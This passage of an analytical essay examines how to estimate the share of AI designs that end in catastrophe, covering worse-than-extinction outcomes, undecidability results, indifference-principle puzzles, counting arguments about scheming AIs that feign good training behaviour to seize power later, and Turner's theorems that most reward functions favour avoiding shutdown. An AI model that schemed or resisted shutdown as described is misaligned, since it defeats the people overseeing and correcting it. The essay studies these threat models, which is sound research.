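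V in this definition describes the design process, not any one agent. It is an average over all the agents the process might yield and over a prior, which is a probability distribution for how the world works and what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues take the prior to be the designer's uncertainty, so it is a kind of credence. She may not know the facts, or may not have had time to spell out facts and preferences that she could in principle. They don't use the agent's own prior because it is part of the agent, and so part of what they want to evaluate.

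As an invented example, suppose a process for the grid world yields an agent worth 8.0 nine times in ten and an agent worth 0 the rest of the time. Its performance is 0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. That is 0.6 below the baseline of 7.8, so the highest degree of catastrophe it reaches is 0.6/7.8, or about 0.08. The process is far from half-catastrophic, even though one agent in ten loses all of the baseline's value. A process whose agents are all worth 7.2 would get the same score.

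To score single designs, we can use the inner expectation in the performance formula, which holds the agent and the facts about the world fixed, instead of averaging over agents. Comparing this expectation with 3.9 for each agent shows that 10% of designs are half-catastrophic in the mixed process and 0% in the uniform one. The two reference values should remain averages. If someone recalculated V⊥ for one actual set of preferences, the simplest distribution might happen to put everything on the square that people want most, and the "orthogonal" value would be close to 10.

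Even the inner expectation doesn't show an agent's risk, because it averages over luck. An agent with an expectation of 7.2 might earn 7.2 every time, or it might earn 8.0 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Its risk is the probability that it actually earns 3.9 or less, which is 0% in the first case and 10% in the second.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

The degree η can't exceed 1, so Marklund and colleagues' scale doesn't distinguish a ruined city from a city of spiders. Some writers on AI think this difference matters more than any other. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed that designers should keep well away from any design whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His example is a machine that contains an exact formula for human values. If a single error reversed the formula's sign, the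 machine would work to make things as bad as possible by human standards, a failure that isn't possible in a machine without such a formula.

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes a less exotic near miss. A team tries to build a friendly AI and gives it a goal that involves creating human-like beings in good conditions. Because of a mistake, the conditions are bad for them, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable beings. An AI designed only to make paperclips would not aim to create such beings. If this is the main danger, the risk of a near miss is zero for teams that never try to make their AI friendly or that fully succeed, and highest somewhere in between. More work on friendliness could then make things worse for a while.

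One commenter on *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* replied that the essay's near misses, such as the bliss virus, seemed better than dying. Another argued that builders are too unreliable to get that close, and are far more likely to make an AI that kills everyone. A third argued that nearly every AI with no special interest in people would kill them, since people are made of useful material and are right next to where the AI starts.

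The essay's author didn't accept that last point. He said that evolution wasn't aimed at protecting other species, yet it produced humans, who sign treaties to protect whales. A commenter objected that humans can't reasonably treat themselves as a random sample of possible intelligences and conclude that the next one will resemble them. That objection seems right, but it only weakens the case for optimism and doesn't show that the next intelligence will be deadly.

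However, a design that misses friendliness by a wide margin may not bring a quick and painless end. According to Gloor, an AI that nobody controls could cause suffering as a by-product, through worker programs that can suffer, detailed simulations of evolution, or wars with other AIs. He suspects that an AI with an easy goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, would cause more suffering than one that turns everything into paperclips, because it would have more resources to spare for such activities.

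None of these writers offers evidence on how common the various outcomes are, so it remains open whether near misses are worse on average. But if even a few of them are much worse than extinction, a single fraction can point a decision the wrong way. Take two invented populations:

| Population | Good outcome | Extinction | Worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless projects | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
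| Careful projects | 30% | 65% | 5% |

The careless projects end in catastrophe 90% of the time and the careful ones 70% of the time. If a good outcome scores 1, extinction 0 and the worst outcome −w, the careless projects average 0.1 − 0.001w and the careful ones 0.3 − 0.05w. The careless projects therefore score higher for anyone who thinks the worst outcome is more than about four times as bad as the good one is good (w above about 4).

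So the useful answer is a list giving the share of designs that lead to each kind of outcome. The essay *Varieties of doom* also describes doom as "a distribution over AI outcomes", some of them less bad than death and some worse. A list also avoids assuming that success is always good. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent suffering on a vast scale. A team might, for example, want an AI that punishes its enemies and succeed in building it.

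### Undefined and uncomputable proportions

Even when all of this is settled, the proportion may be impossible to calculate, or it may not exist at all.

Rice's theorem, which stood in the way of counting identical programs once, also rules out a program that sorts every design correctly into catastrophic and safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply it to AI, and the proof is short. Take any program P, and build an AI that first runs P and does something catastrophic only if P finishes. If P runs forever, the AI never does anything. A perfect sorter would label this AI catastrophic exactly when P finishes, so it could tell for every program whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. (The theorem covers only what a program computes, so applying it here means fixing the surroundings and ignoring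 how long the AI takes to act.)

The theorem rules out a program that decides every case, but it doesn't prevent a program from deciding a particular case, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses. Melo and colleagues describe a family of AIs that are safe by construction. The builders start with a model that always finishes, use a second program, the checker, to test whether each output is acceptable, and replace any rejected output with a harmless one. The hard part is writing a checker that is always right. The guarantee can also fail when the model runs in a loop, as autonomous agents do, because the checker was defined for one output at a time and the whole system might never stop.

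The theorem also doesn't establish how often a sorter would have to fail. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* shows that for Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one method can tell whether a program finishes for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. The method works because, as Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) put it informally in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, the tape has an end and most of the machines soon fall off it. It is therefore unlikely to help with the programs people actually write.

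A set may have an exact probability even if no program can always tell what belongs to it. The standard example is the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's halting probability, Ω. This is the probability that a program eventually stops running if its binary digits are chosen by coin tosses, which end as soon as the digits form a complete program. In the programming language used, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so a given program of n digits comes up with probability 2^(−n). If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 110 ran forever, the halting probability would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

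A language that can express any computation has infinitely many programs, and Ω is the sum of 2^(−n) over all the programs that finish, where n is a program's length in bits. *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* (2009) defines Ω formally and states that it is always strictly between 0 and 1. So Ω is a definite number, although nobody can compute more than a finite number of its digits, as *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) notes.

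Someone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could run all programs side by side and add up the weights of those that finish until the total reached the known digits. Any program of up to n digits that was still running would then run forever, because if it finished, its weight would push the total above Ω. Knowing the share of programs that finish precisely enough would therefore reveal whether each short program finishes. The weights of the programs that lead to catastrophe also add up to an exact proportion, even if no program can identify which ones they are.

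Ω depends on how the program is drawn. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) treats it as a family of numbers, one for each universal machine. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) objects to calling it the halting probability, because if a person first picks a length by any random rule and then tosses a coin that many times, the probability of getting a program that finishes is always less than Ω. That is correct, but it is a different way of drawing programs from the one that defines Ω.

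Another way of counting gives no number at all. Bienvenu and colleagues count every program of up to n digits equally, take the fraction that finishes, and let n grow. They prove that for a standard class of efficient programming languages, this fraction never settles down to a limit. The fraction is definite for each n, but the share of all programs that finish is undefined under this way of counting, and no amount of computing power would change that.

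### One world or many

So far we have assumed that each design runs alone in its own world, but real teams share one world. Suppose that ten teams each build a machine with an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. If each machine ran in its own copy of the world, about 10% of the worlds would end in catastrophe.

If ten machines share a world and each independently has a 10% risk of failure, the risk of catastrophe depends on what the machines can do to each other. Gloor expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage over its competitors. In that case, the first machine determines the outcome, and the risk is 10% as long as speed is unrelated to safety. If a hasty team finishes first with a machine that has a 50% risk, the risk for the world is 50%, however careful the other teams are. If no machine can stop the others and a single failure causes catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9^10,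 or about 65%. If safe machines can hold back dangerous ones whenever they are at least equal in number, catastrophe requires at least six failures out of ten, which has a probability of about 0.015%.

*Success without dignity* describes a hopeful version of this last case, in which making AIs of roughly human ability safe is easy and takes few resources, so safe ones greatly outnumber unsafe ones. But the low figure depends on the failures being independent. Teams that work from the same value specification could all inherit the same flaw. If the ten machines always failed together, the probability of catastrophe would go back to 10%.

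When AIs share a world, it is also harder to say which design led to the catastrophe. One commenter on *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* imagined an AI ordered to leave people alone and build things out of Jupiter. If it didn't prevent further AI development, somebody on Earth could later build another AI that turned the planet into paperclips, killing the first AI's builders even though their AI had done no harm.

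If we judge a design by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the machine, the Jupiter AI is not to blame, but the judgment then depends on what rival machines would have done. In Marklund and colleagues' grid world, an agent with a value of 3 is more than half-catastrophic when the baseline is 7.8. If a rival's machine would otherwise have lowered the baseline to 1, the same agent counts as an improvement. If the rival's machine would have lowered it to 0, the baseline would equal the orthogonal value and the definition would no longer apply.

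The proportion of designs that would lead to catastrophe makes most sense if we imagine each design running in its own copy of the same world, with the same rivals in every copy. Whether the actual world survives all the machines people build is a different question, about a single event. To answer it, we would also need to know the order in which the machines arrive and what each can do to the others.

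## Counting every design equally

The easiest way to weight designs is to count them all equally, which gave 40% in the earlier example of five designs. This requires no knowledge of how teams build AI.

The usual justification for equal weights is the principle of indifference, which says that a person should give possibilities equal probability if she has no reason to distinguish between them. If a prize is in one of a hundred identical envelopes, for example, a probability of 1% for each seems right, and anyone who gave the third envelope 50% would need a reason. Equal weights also seem modest, because unequal weights imply knowledge that the person may not have. The principle is appealing here because there are no past attempts that we could count.

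### Chords and cubes

The rule requires a list of possibilities, and there is often more than one way to make one. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed how badly the resulting answers can disagree. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

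- She could pick the two ends at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second end lands on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
- She could pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The triangle's sides lie half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer if the point is in the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
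- She could pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example shows the same problem with simpler arithmetic. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2. But a half-metre cube has a face area of 1/4 of a square metre and a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so the probability is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

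Designs have the same problem, because we could count programs, behaviors or goals. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 programs, all written by teams aiming at one value specification, some behave identically, and some that behave differently still pursue the same goal.

| Goal the program ended up with | Outcome | Distinct behaviours | Source codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the specification asks for | Safe | 6 | 900 |
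| As many paperclips as possible | Catastrophe | 2 | 50 |
| As many staples as possible | Catastrophe | 2 | 50 |

Two of the three goals are catastrophic, so counting goals gives 67%. Counting behaviours gives 40% (4 of 10), and counting source codes gives 10% (100 of 1,000). Someone who knows nothing about how the programs came about has no more reason to use one column than another.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that if one quantity explains another, indifference applies only to the first, which would sometimes settle the choice. If the factory's machine is set by side length, the length explains the volume, and on this rule the answer is 1/2. Belrose and Pope (2024) discuss the rule in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* but don't accept it.

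A program's source code explains its behaviour, so Huemer's restriction favours counting codes over behaviours. But the code is in turn explained by what the team knew and chose, which takes us back to the building process. Since people know something about how teams work, we don't need indifference at the level where Huemer would allow it.

### Looking for a symmetry

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that Bertrand's problem had a single right answer. The problem doesn't state the circle's exact size or position, so he argued that the answer should stay the same if the circle is a little larger or a little to the left. If the chords are made by throwing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it, Jaynes showed that only one way of spreading the straws meets this requirement, and it gives a probability of 1/2.

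We can describe each straw's line by its direction and its distance from the circle's centre. The radius method spreads the lines evenly over both. Moving the circle changes the distance by the same amount for all lines with the same direction, so an even spread stays even. The midpoint method puts more lines near the rim than near the centre, and moving the circle changes that pattern.

A similar argument works for some cube factories. If the answer shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, every doubling in size should get the same probability. Suppose the sides run from 1 to 100 centimetres. Then a side of at most 10 centimetres has probability 1/2, because going from 1 to 10 takes as many doublings as going from 10 to 100. Areas run from 1 to 10,000 and volumes from 1 to 1,000,000. The 10-centimetre cube, with an area of 100 and a volume of 1,000, is halfway in doublings on those scales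 too, so all three methods now agree. But if the cubes can be as small as you like, there are infinitely many doublings, and their probabilities can't all be equal and add up to 1.

Programs have symmetries. Renaming the variables in a program doesn't change what it does, and neither does swapping two hidden units of a neural network together with their connections. That is a reason to give the original and the altered version the same weight. But either both versions are catastrophic or both are safe, so these symmetries don't determine the total weight of the catastrophic designs.

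To settle the proportion, a symmetry would have to pair catastrophic designs with safe ones, as moving the circle turns long chords into short ones. It is hard to see why builders would be equally likely to produce either design in a pair. Jaynes's argument applies to the straws because nobody throws them accurately enough for a small shift of the circle to matter. A team working from a value specification, by contrast, is trying to build the safe design and avoid its catastrophic counterpart.

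### Infinite lists

Yampolskiy's numbered list of minds never ends, and the items on an endless list can't all have equal weights that add up to 1. Suppose every program on the list has the same weight w. If w is greater than zero, a finite number of programs is enough to bring the total above 1. For example, if w is one in a million, a million and one programs are enough. If w is zero, the weights of all the programs add up to zero.

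Mathematicians can get round this by dropping the rule that the weight of an infinite set is the sum of its members' weights. Each program can then have weight zero while the whole list has weight 1. But this doesn't determine the share of an infinite set such as the catastrophic programs, because many different assignments give every program the same weight and give that set different shares.

Another idea is to go down the list, keep track of the fraction of catastrophic programs so far, and see what value it approaches. Suppose there are infinitely many safe programs, S1, S2, S3 and so on, and infinitely many catastrophic ones, C1, C2, C3 and so on. Here are two ways of listing them:

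- S1, C1, S2, C2, S3, C3, … The fraction of catastrophic programs approaches 1/2.
- S1, S2, C1, S3, S4, C2, … The fraction approaches 1/3.

Both lists contain every program exactly once, but the catastrophic ones are further apart in the second. Spacing them differently can give any fraction from 0 to 1, and some orderings give no value at all. One such list has one safe program, then two catastrophic ones, four safe ones, eight catastrophic ones, and so on. The catastrophic fraction is 2/3 at the end of every catastrophic block and falls to just under 1/3 by the end of the next safe block, so it never settles on a value.

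Choosing a limiting share therefore requires a reason to prefer one order. The natural choice is to list programs by length, but length depends on the programming language. The share among all programs up to a given length, counted equally, may also never approach a limit as that length increases, as Bienvenu and colleagues proved for the share of programs that finish.

The problem doesn't arise for real machines, because their memory is finite. A neural network of a given size, with each of its numbers stored to a fixed precision, has finitely many possible settings. Every setting can then count equally, and the share that would be catastrophic is a definite number. It still isn't clear why anyone should expect builders to be equally likely to choose each one.

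### Counting schemers

The best-known counting argument about AI concerns schemers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later. Suppose builders reward an AI for collecting gold coins within a limited stretch of training, called an episode. An AI will score well if it wants exactly that, something very closely tied to it, or the reward itself, all of which are fairly specific goals. A schemer, however, could want paperclips over all of time, or staples, or happiness, because any of these would give it a reason to collect coins now in order to pursue its goal later.

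Carlsmith calls the following inference the strict counting argument: more goals lead to scheming than to high scores in other ways, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. He notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so "count" is a loose word for assigning weights to goals.

He doesn't rely on the strict version, because equal weights ignore what training selects for. Almost every arrangement of car parts isn't a car, but factories still produce cars. He uses a made-up ratio to show how quickly selection can overcome a large numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of training can cut the remaining goals in half. A hundred steps are then enough to cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million.

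Carlsmith does find a "hazy" version of the counting argument persuasive. His reasoning is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong account of why training won't produce one. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. It concerns how worried we should be, and it gives no figure for the share of designs that scheme. Even if we knew that share, we wouldn't know how many designs lead to catastrophe, because safeguards might stop some schemers and some of the other models might be dangerous too.

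### A parody, and a reply

Belrose and Pope answer both versions with a parody. A network that memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones, while a network that has learned the real pattern must do something specific. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, so we should expect training to produce one.

They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. The network trained on only 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Networks trained on this task do generalise to problems they haven't seen, which would practically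 never happen if every function were equally likely.

Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training doesn't end up at them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on new examples. This produced networks that were almost perfect on the training data and about as accurate as coin tosses on everything else. Many of these lie close to the network that ordinary training finds, which was right on 98.5% of new examples.

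Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They say it works for dice only because people make dice to land evenly, and that it can give any event a probability of 50%, since the event either happens or doesn't. Without the principle, they see little reason to expect schemers and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to take memorisation seriously before anyone had tried training large networks. He gives the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should take seriously the idea that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he recently went golfing, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting gave a bad prediction about his leisure,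 but that tells us little about what he likes to eat. Carlsmith accepts that weighting every restaurant equally may be wrong, since Bob might choose a type of food before he chooses a place. Weighting the restaurants equally gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, while weighting the three types of food equally gives 33%.

He also asked what the critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer and there is no other evidence, most people would say that any particular inhabitant has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though the town wasn't designed to produce random outcomes as a die is.

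The parody seems to defeat the strict argument, because it has the same form and its prediction was wrong by an enormous margin. But the failure of an argument for schemers is not evidence against schemers, and a figure as low as 0.1% needs such evidence. Belrose and Pope offer some. For example, they say training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. If that holds for powerful systems, it is a much better reason for confidence than anything about indifference, and Carlsmith agreed that it was the more interesting line to pursue.

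They also disagree about whether goals are the right things to count, which is a question even if one accepts Huemer's restriction. Belrose and Pope think that an AI learns many habits of behaviour and that people then describe some of these as a goal. If so, it is a mistake to treat all goals as equally likely. Carlsmith points out that people buy tickets to New York because they want to go there, so at least in humans a goal can explain behaviour. Which description is right presumably varies from one AI to another.

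In the discussion under their essay, some defenders of counting said they had never meant to weight every function equally. One of them proposed weighting each goal by how strongly training favours it, or by how simple it is. A critic then asked what the counting still added to the argument. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. Nearly all possible guesses about the coin's bias are wrong, but that is no reason to doubt that the bias is close to 60%. The defender replied that you multiply the number of cases by their relative probability, and that on every reasonable weighting, most goals still differ from human values. That may be so, but the claim then depends on which weightings are reasonable, and we can't determine that by counting goals.

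### Counting ways to generalise

Carlsmith's argument counts goals of every kind, including paperclips and staples. The builders of a friendly design have already fixed a specification, so one might instead count the ways of extending it to cases it doesn't settle. A specification that is a complete formula leaves no such cases, but agents that follow the same text or set of examples can agree on every case it covers and still differ on others.

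Suppose a specification leaves ten yes-or-no questions open, so it has 2^10, or 1,024, possible extensions. If a wrong answer to any of the ten would be fatal, 1,023 of the extensions, or 99.9%, are catastrophic. If only one question is that dangerous, the share is 50%. It is also 50% if all ten are dangerous but so alike that any agent would give them all the same answer, because then there are only two extensions. So even when every design is weighted equally, the share depends on which extensions count as real possibilities.

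The parody about addition applies to this kind of count. The 992 solved problems are like a specification that the network has to extend to nearly 100 million other problems. Almost all possible extensions are wrong, yet the builders still get roughly the one they meant. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave an example with goals. An AI trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new games, but the AI learned to go for the coin.

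Schemers are harder to eliminate with more training examples because, as another commenter observed, every goal is compatible with the examples if the AI gives the right answers in order to be released. An agent that honestly misreads the specification will eventually get an example wrong, but one that understands it perfectly and wants staples can keep answering correctly. Success with addition or with the coin is therefore good evidence about misreadings but much weaker evidence about schemers, especially since the systems in those experiments were too weak to scheme.

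### Does "random" mean anything?

Bertrand's problem came up again in a 2026 online exchange about AI, where one participant argued that it shows "random" has no meaning until someone describes the sampling process. People who talk about a random goal describe a future AI, which is very complicated, by one simple property. Giving equal weights to the values of that property may not give equal weights to anything else, just as a world map can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

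A critic replied that the same problem arises in choosing a space, because a person could spread her uncertainty over many spaces, and minds that value human happiness take up little room in almost all of them. The first participant answered that this reply is itself a counting argument. It gives the possible spaces equal weight, and nobody has given a reason for doing so.

The critic also gave a more concrete case, a huge neural network of fixed size with each number stored to a fixed precision. Some of the possible settings of those numbers would produce a superintelligence, and the critic expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those settings to be friendly. This case avoids Bertrand's difficulty because the settings are definite and finite in number, so the fraction has a value even though no one can check it.

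The first participant thought this was a more reasonable starting point, but answered with a comparison from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs. Yet legs are common among such animals, because evolution doesn't pick DNA sequences at random. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that selects for machines that don't kill us, and we can't work that out from the number of possible designs.

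The critic's own illustrative figures support this. He put the odds that a random superintelligent network is friendly at something like 1 in 10^9999. He then supposed that starting from a network already trained on other data would raise the chance to perhaps 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. He said these were just the first numbers that came to mind. If training can raise the odds that much, the starting figure is almost useless for predicting a team's chance of success.

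### Turner's theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the most careful attempt to define "most goals", and it does so without weighting all possible goals. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. They shuffle a set of rewards among the states in every possible way and ask which action is best after each shuffle.

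Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
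| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six rows, and staying alive is best in four. The same happens with any other three different rewards. In general, "most" goals favour a set of outcomes B over a set A, by a factor of at least n, if every choice of rewards satisfies

(number of shuffles that favour B) ≥ n × (number of shuffles that favour A).

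In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Turner, Smith and colleagues used the case n = 1, where B only has to do at least as well as A. They proved that, under certain conditions, an action is optimal for most reward functions in this sense if the options it leads to include a relabelled copy of the options another action leads to. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to agents that don't choose optimally, as long as shuffling the rewards can redirect their choices. The extended result doesn't cover an agent that chooses death whatever the rewards are.

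This definition solves the problem of infinity because each of the infinitely many reward functions has only finitely many shuffles, and the inequality has to hold within each of these finite groups. The result also gives an actual probability under any weighting that treats all shuffles of the same rewards alike. If no two outcomes tie, the probability that Pac-Man's best choice is to stay alive is then exactly 2/3.

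So shuffling is a symmetry that links catastrophic designs with safe ones, which a version of Jaynes's argument about designs would need. But a team with a value specification isn't equally likely to produce every shuffle. If the specification gives a high score to people thriving and a low one to people dying, one of the shuffles swaps these scores. A team could conceivably do that by accident, as with Yudkowsky's reversed sign, but that is less likely than getting the scores the right way round.

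The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If Pac-Man could die in three places and each counted as a separate outcome, there would be five outcomes, and staying alive would be best in only two-fifths of the shuffles. Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either builders have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would care no more about Dreamland than about being shut down. In the second case, we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do.

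Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had shuffled goals. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added as options, three-quarters of the shuffles would favour a crime. The existence of these shuffles doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligent agent to be similar, since even imperfect moral learning would teach it that disempowering humanity is wrong.

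That last step is open to dispute. Turner (2022) had already argued in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it, because it searches for plans that score well on its own objective. Thorstad's examples of language models giving morally sensible answers show that the models know what people want, but they are weaker evidence about what a more powerful agent would pursue. His main point is that the number of shuffles that favour a crime is no guide to how likely an agent is to have such values, and this doesn't depend on the disputed step.

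Turner wrote in the dissertation that since most agent goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems support a statement about most shuffles of a reward function, so concluding "very probably" requires assuming that the agent's actual goal is something like a random draw from those shuffles.

Turner later rejected this way of arguing and described the counting arguments in his own two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant. He also came to think that the theorems rested on a mistaken picture of training, in which an AI ends up pursuing whatever its builders reward. He argued that in modern methods the reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, which doesn't make the reward the network's goal. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned in a footnote that they were using "reward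 function" loosely for a trained agent's goals. Turner still worried about people deliberately directing AI agents at large projects, and he said he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy.

The proofs are about shuffled rewards and are still correct, but Turner gave up the step from them to a prediction about trained networks. He thought a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of a network's possible settings leads to scheming, including how many settings produce the same behaviour. He considered that much harder than counting functions.

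## Weighting designs by simplicity

Equal weights can't add up to 1 on an endless list, so the weights have to shrink along it. The usual solution gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), as in Chaitin's Ω, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.

The total stays at or below 1 as long as no complete program is the beginning of another. Suppose a toy language has just three programs for powerful agents, of which 0 and 110 are safe and 10 is catastrophic. Of the eight possible three-bit strings, four begin with 0, two with 10 and one with 110. No string begins with two of the programs, because then one program would be the beginning of the other. The weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are therefore non-overlapping shares of the eight strings, so they can't add up to more than 1. The same reasoning applies to longer programs,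 because a program of L bits begins 2^(n−L) of the 2^n strings of n bits.

Dividing the weight of the catastrophic designs by the total weight, here 7/8, gives the proportion that leads to catastrophe: (1/4)/(7/8) = 2/7, or about 29%. The same calculation works for an infinite population.

The toy language also shows that this weighting is still a kind of equal counting. The weighting treats all strings of random bits as equally likely, and short programs get more weight because more strings begin with them. Anyone who distrusts the principle of indifference can ask why we should count strings of bits equally if we shouldn't count goals and behaviours that way.

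Weighting designs by simplicity does handle Yampolskiy's minds that differ only in their favourite number. Each program must include its number, and larger numbers mostly take more bits. If the rest of the program takes L bits, the infinitely many versions have a total weight of at most 2^(−L). Adding versions of a catastrophic design can still raise its share, but only up to a limit.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

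The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. A design can also be written as a string, such as its source code or the list of numbers in a neural network.

We could weight a design by its shortest program alone, or add up the weights of every program that prints it. The sum is called the design's algorithmic probability. Müller explains in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* that, for a given language, the two methods differ by at most a constant factor.

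Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of weighting in 1964 to give forecasters a prior, a set of probabilities to start from before any data arrive. His universal prior uses a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer given the right instructions. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, defines the prior probability of some data as the chance that the computer's output begins with those data when fair coin flips supply its program. Regular data get a high probability because short programs produce them.

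### Changing the language

In the toy language, the catastrophic design had the program 10. A different language could give it the program 0 and give 10 to the safe design that used to have 0. The proportion would then rise from 2/7 to 4/7, even though the machines had not changed.

The invariance theorem limits how much a design's weight can change when the language changes. If a translator of c bits lets one language run programs written in another, putting it in front of a design's shortest program gives a program for the same design in the new language, so the shortest program grows by at most c bits. If the translator in each direction is at most c bits long, any design's weight changes by a factor of at most 2^c.

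The odds of catastrophic to safe designs can change by more than that. If the new language shortens the programs for all the catastrophic designs by c bits and lengthens those for the safe ones by c bits, the odds change by a factor of 2^(2c). If c is 10 bits, little more than one typed character, the factor is 2^20, and even odds could become about a million to one either way. A one-kilobyte translator has about 8,000 bits, so the factor could be as large as 2^16,000, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

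These are upper limits, so two sensible languages might lengthen safe and catastrophic programs by similar amounts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. It is also easy to design a language that favors a particular output. Müller considers a string of a million random bits, to which an ordinary universal computer would give a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second computer that prints the string whenever its input is 0 and treats any input starting with 1 as a program for the ordinary computer. The second computer is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2.

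The same trick works on designs. Someone could reserve the programs 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to nine 1s followed by a 0, for one catastrophic design, and put ten 1s in front of every other program. That design would have a weight of at least 1,023/1,024, so at least 99.9% of designs would be catastrophic by weight. If they reserved the same programs for a safe design instead, the catastrophic share would be less than 0.1%.

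Solomonoff's defenders can tolerate some of this because a forecaster keeps receiving data. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed languages shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference can be "literally anything". A proportion of designs resembles the second case, since we have no stream of data about catastrophes to reduce the difference.

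A similar problem has already undermined Legg–Hutter intelligence, a well-known simplicity-weighted score. It measures an agent's average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI is an idealised agent that predicts its surroundings with a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI, which was supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible by this measure, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own. With such a change of prior, any computable way of acting can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The paper also shows that AIXI can malfunction badly with a bad prior, because it may never explore enough to correct the prior's bias.

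### Is one language the natural one?

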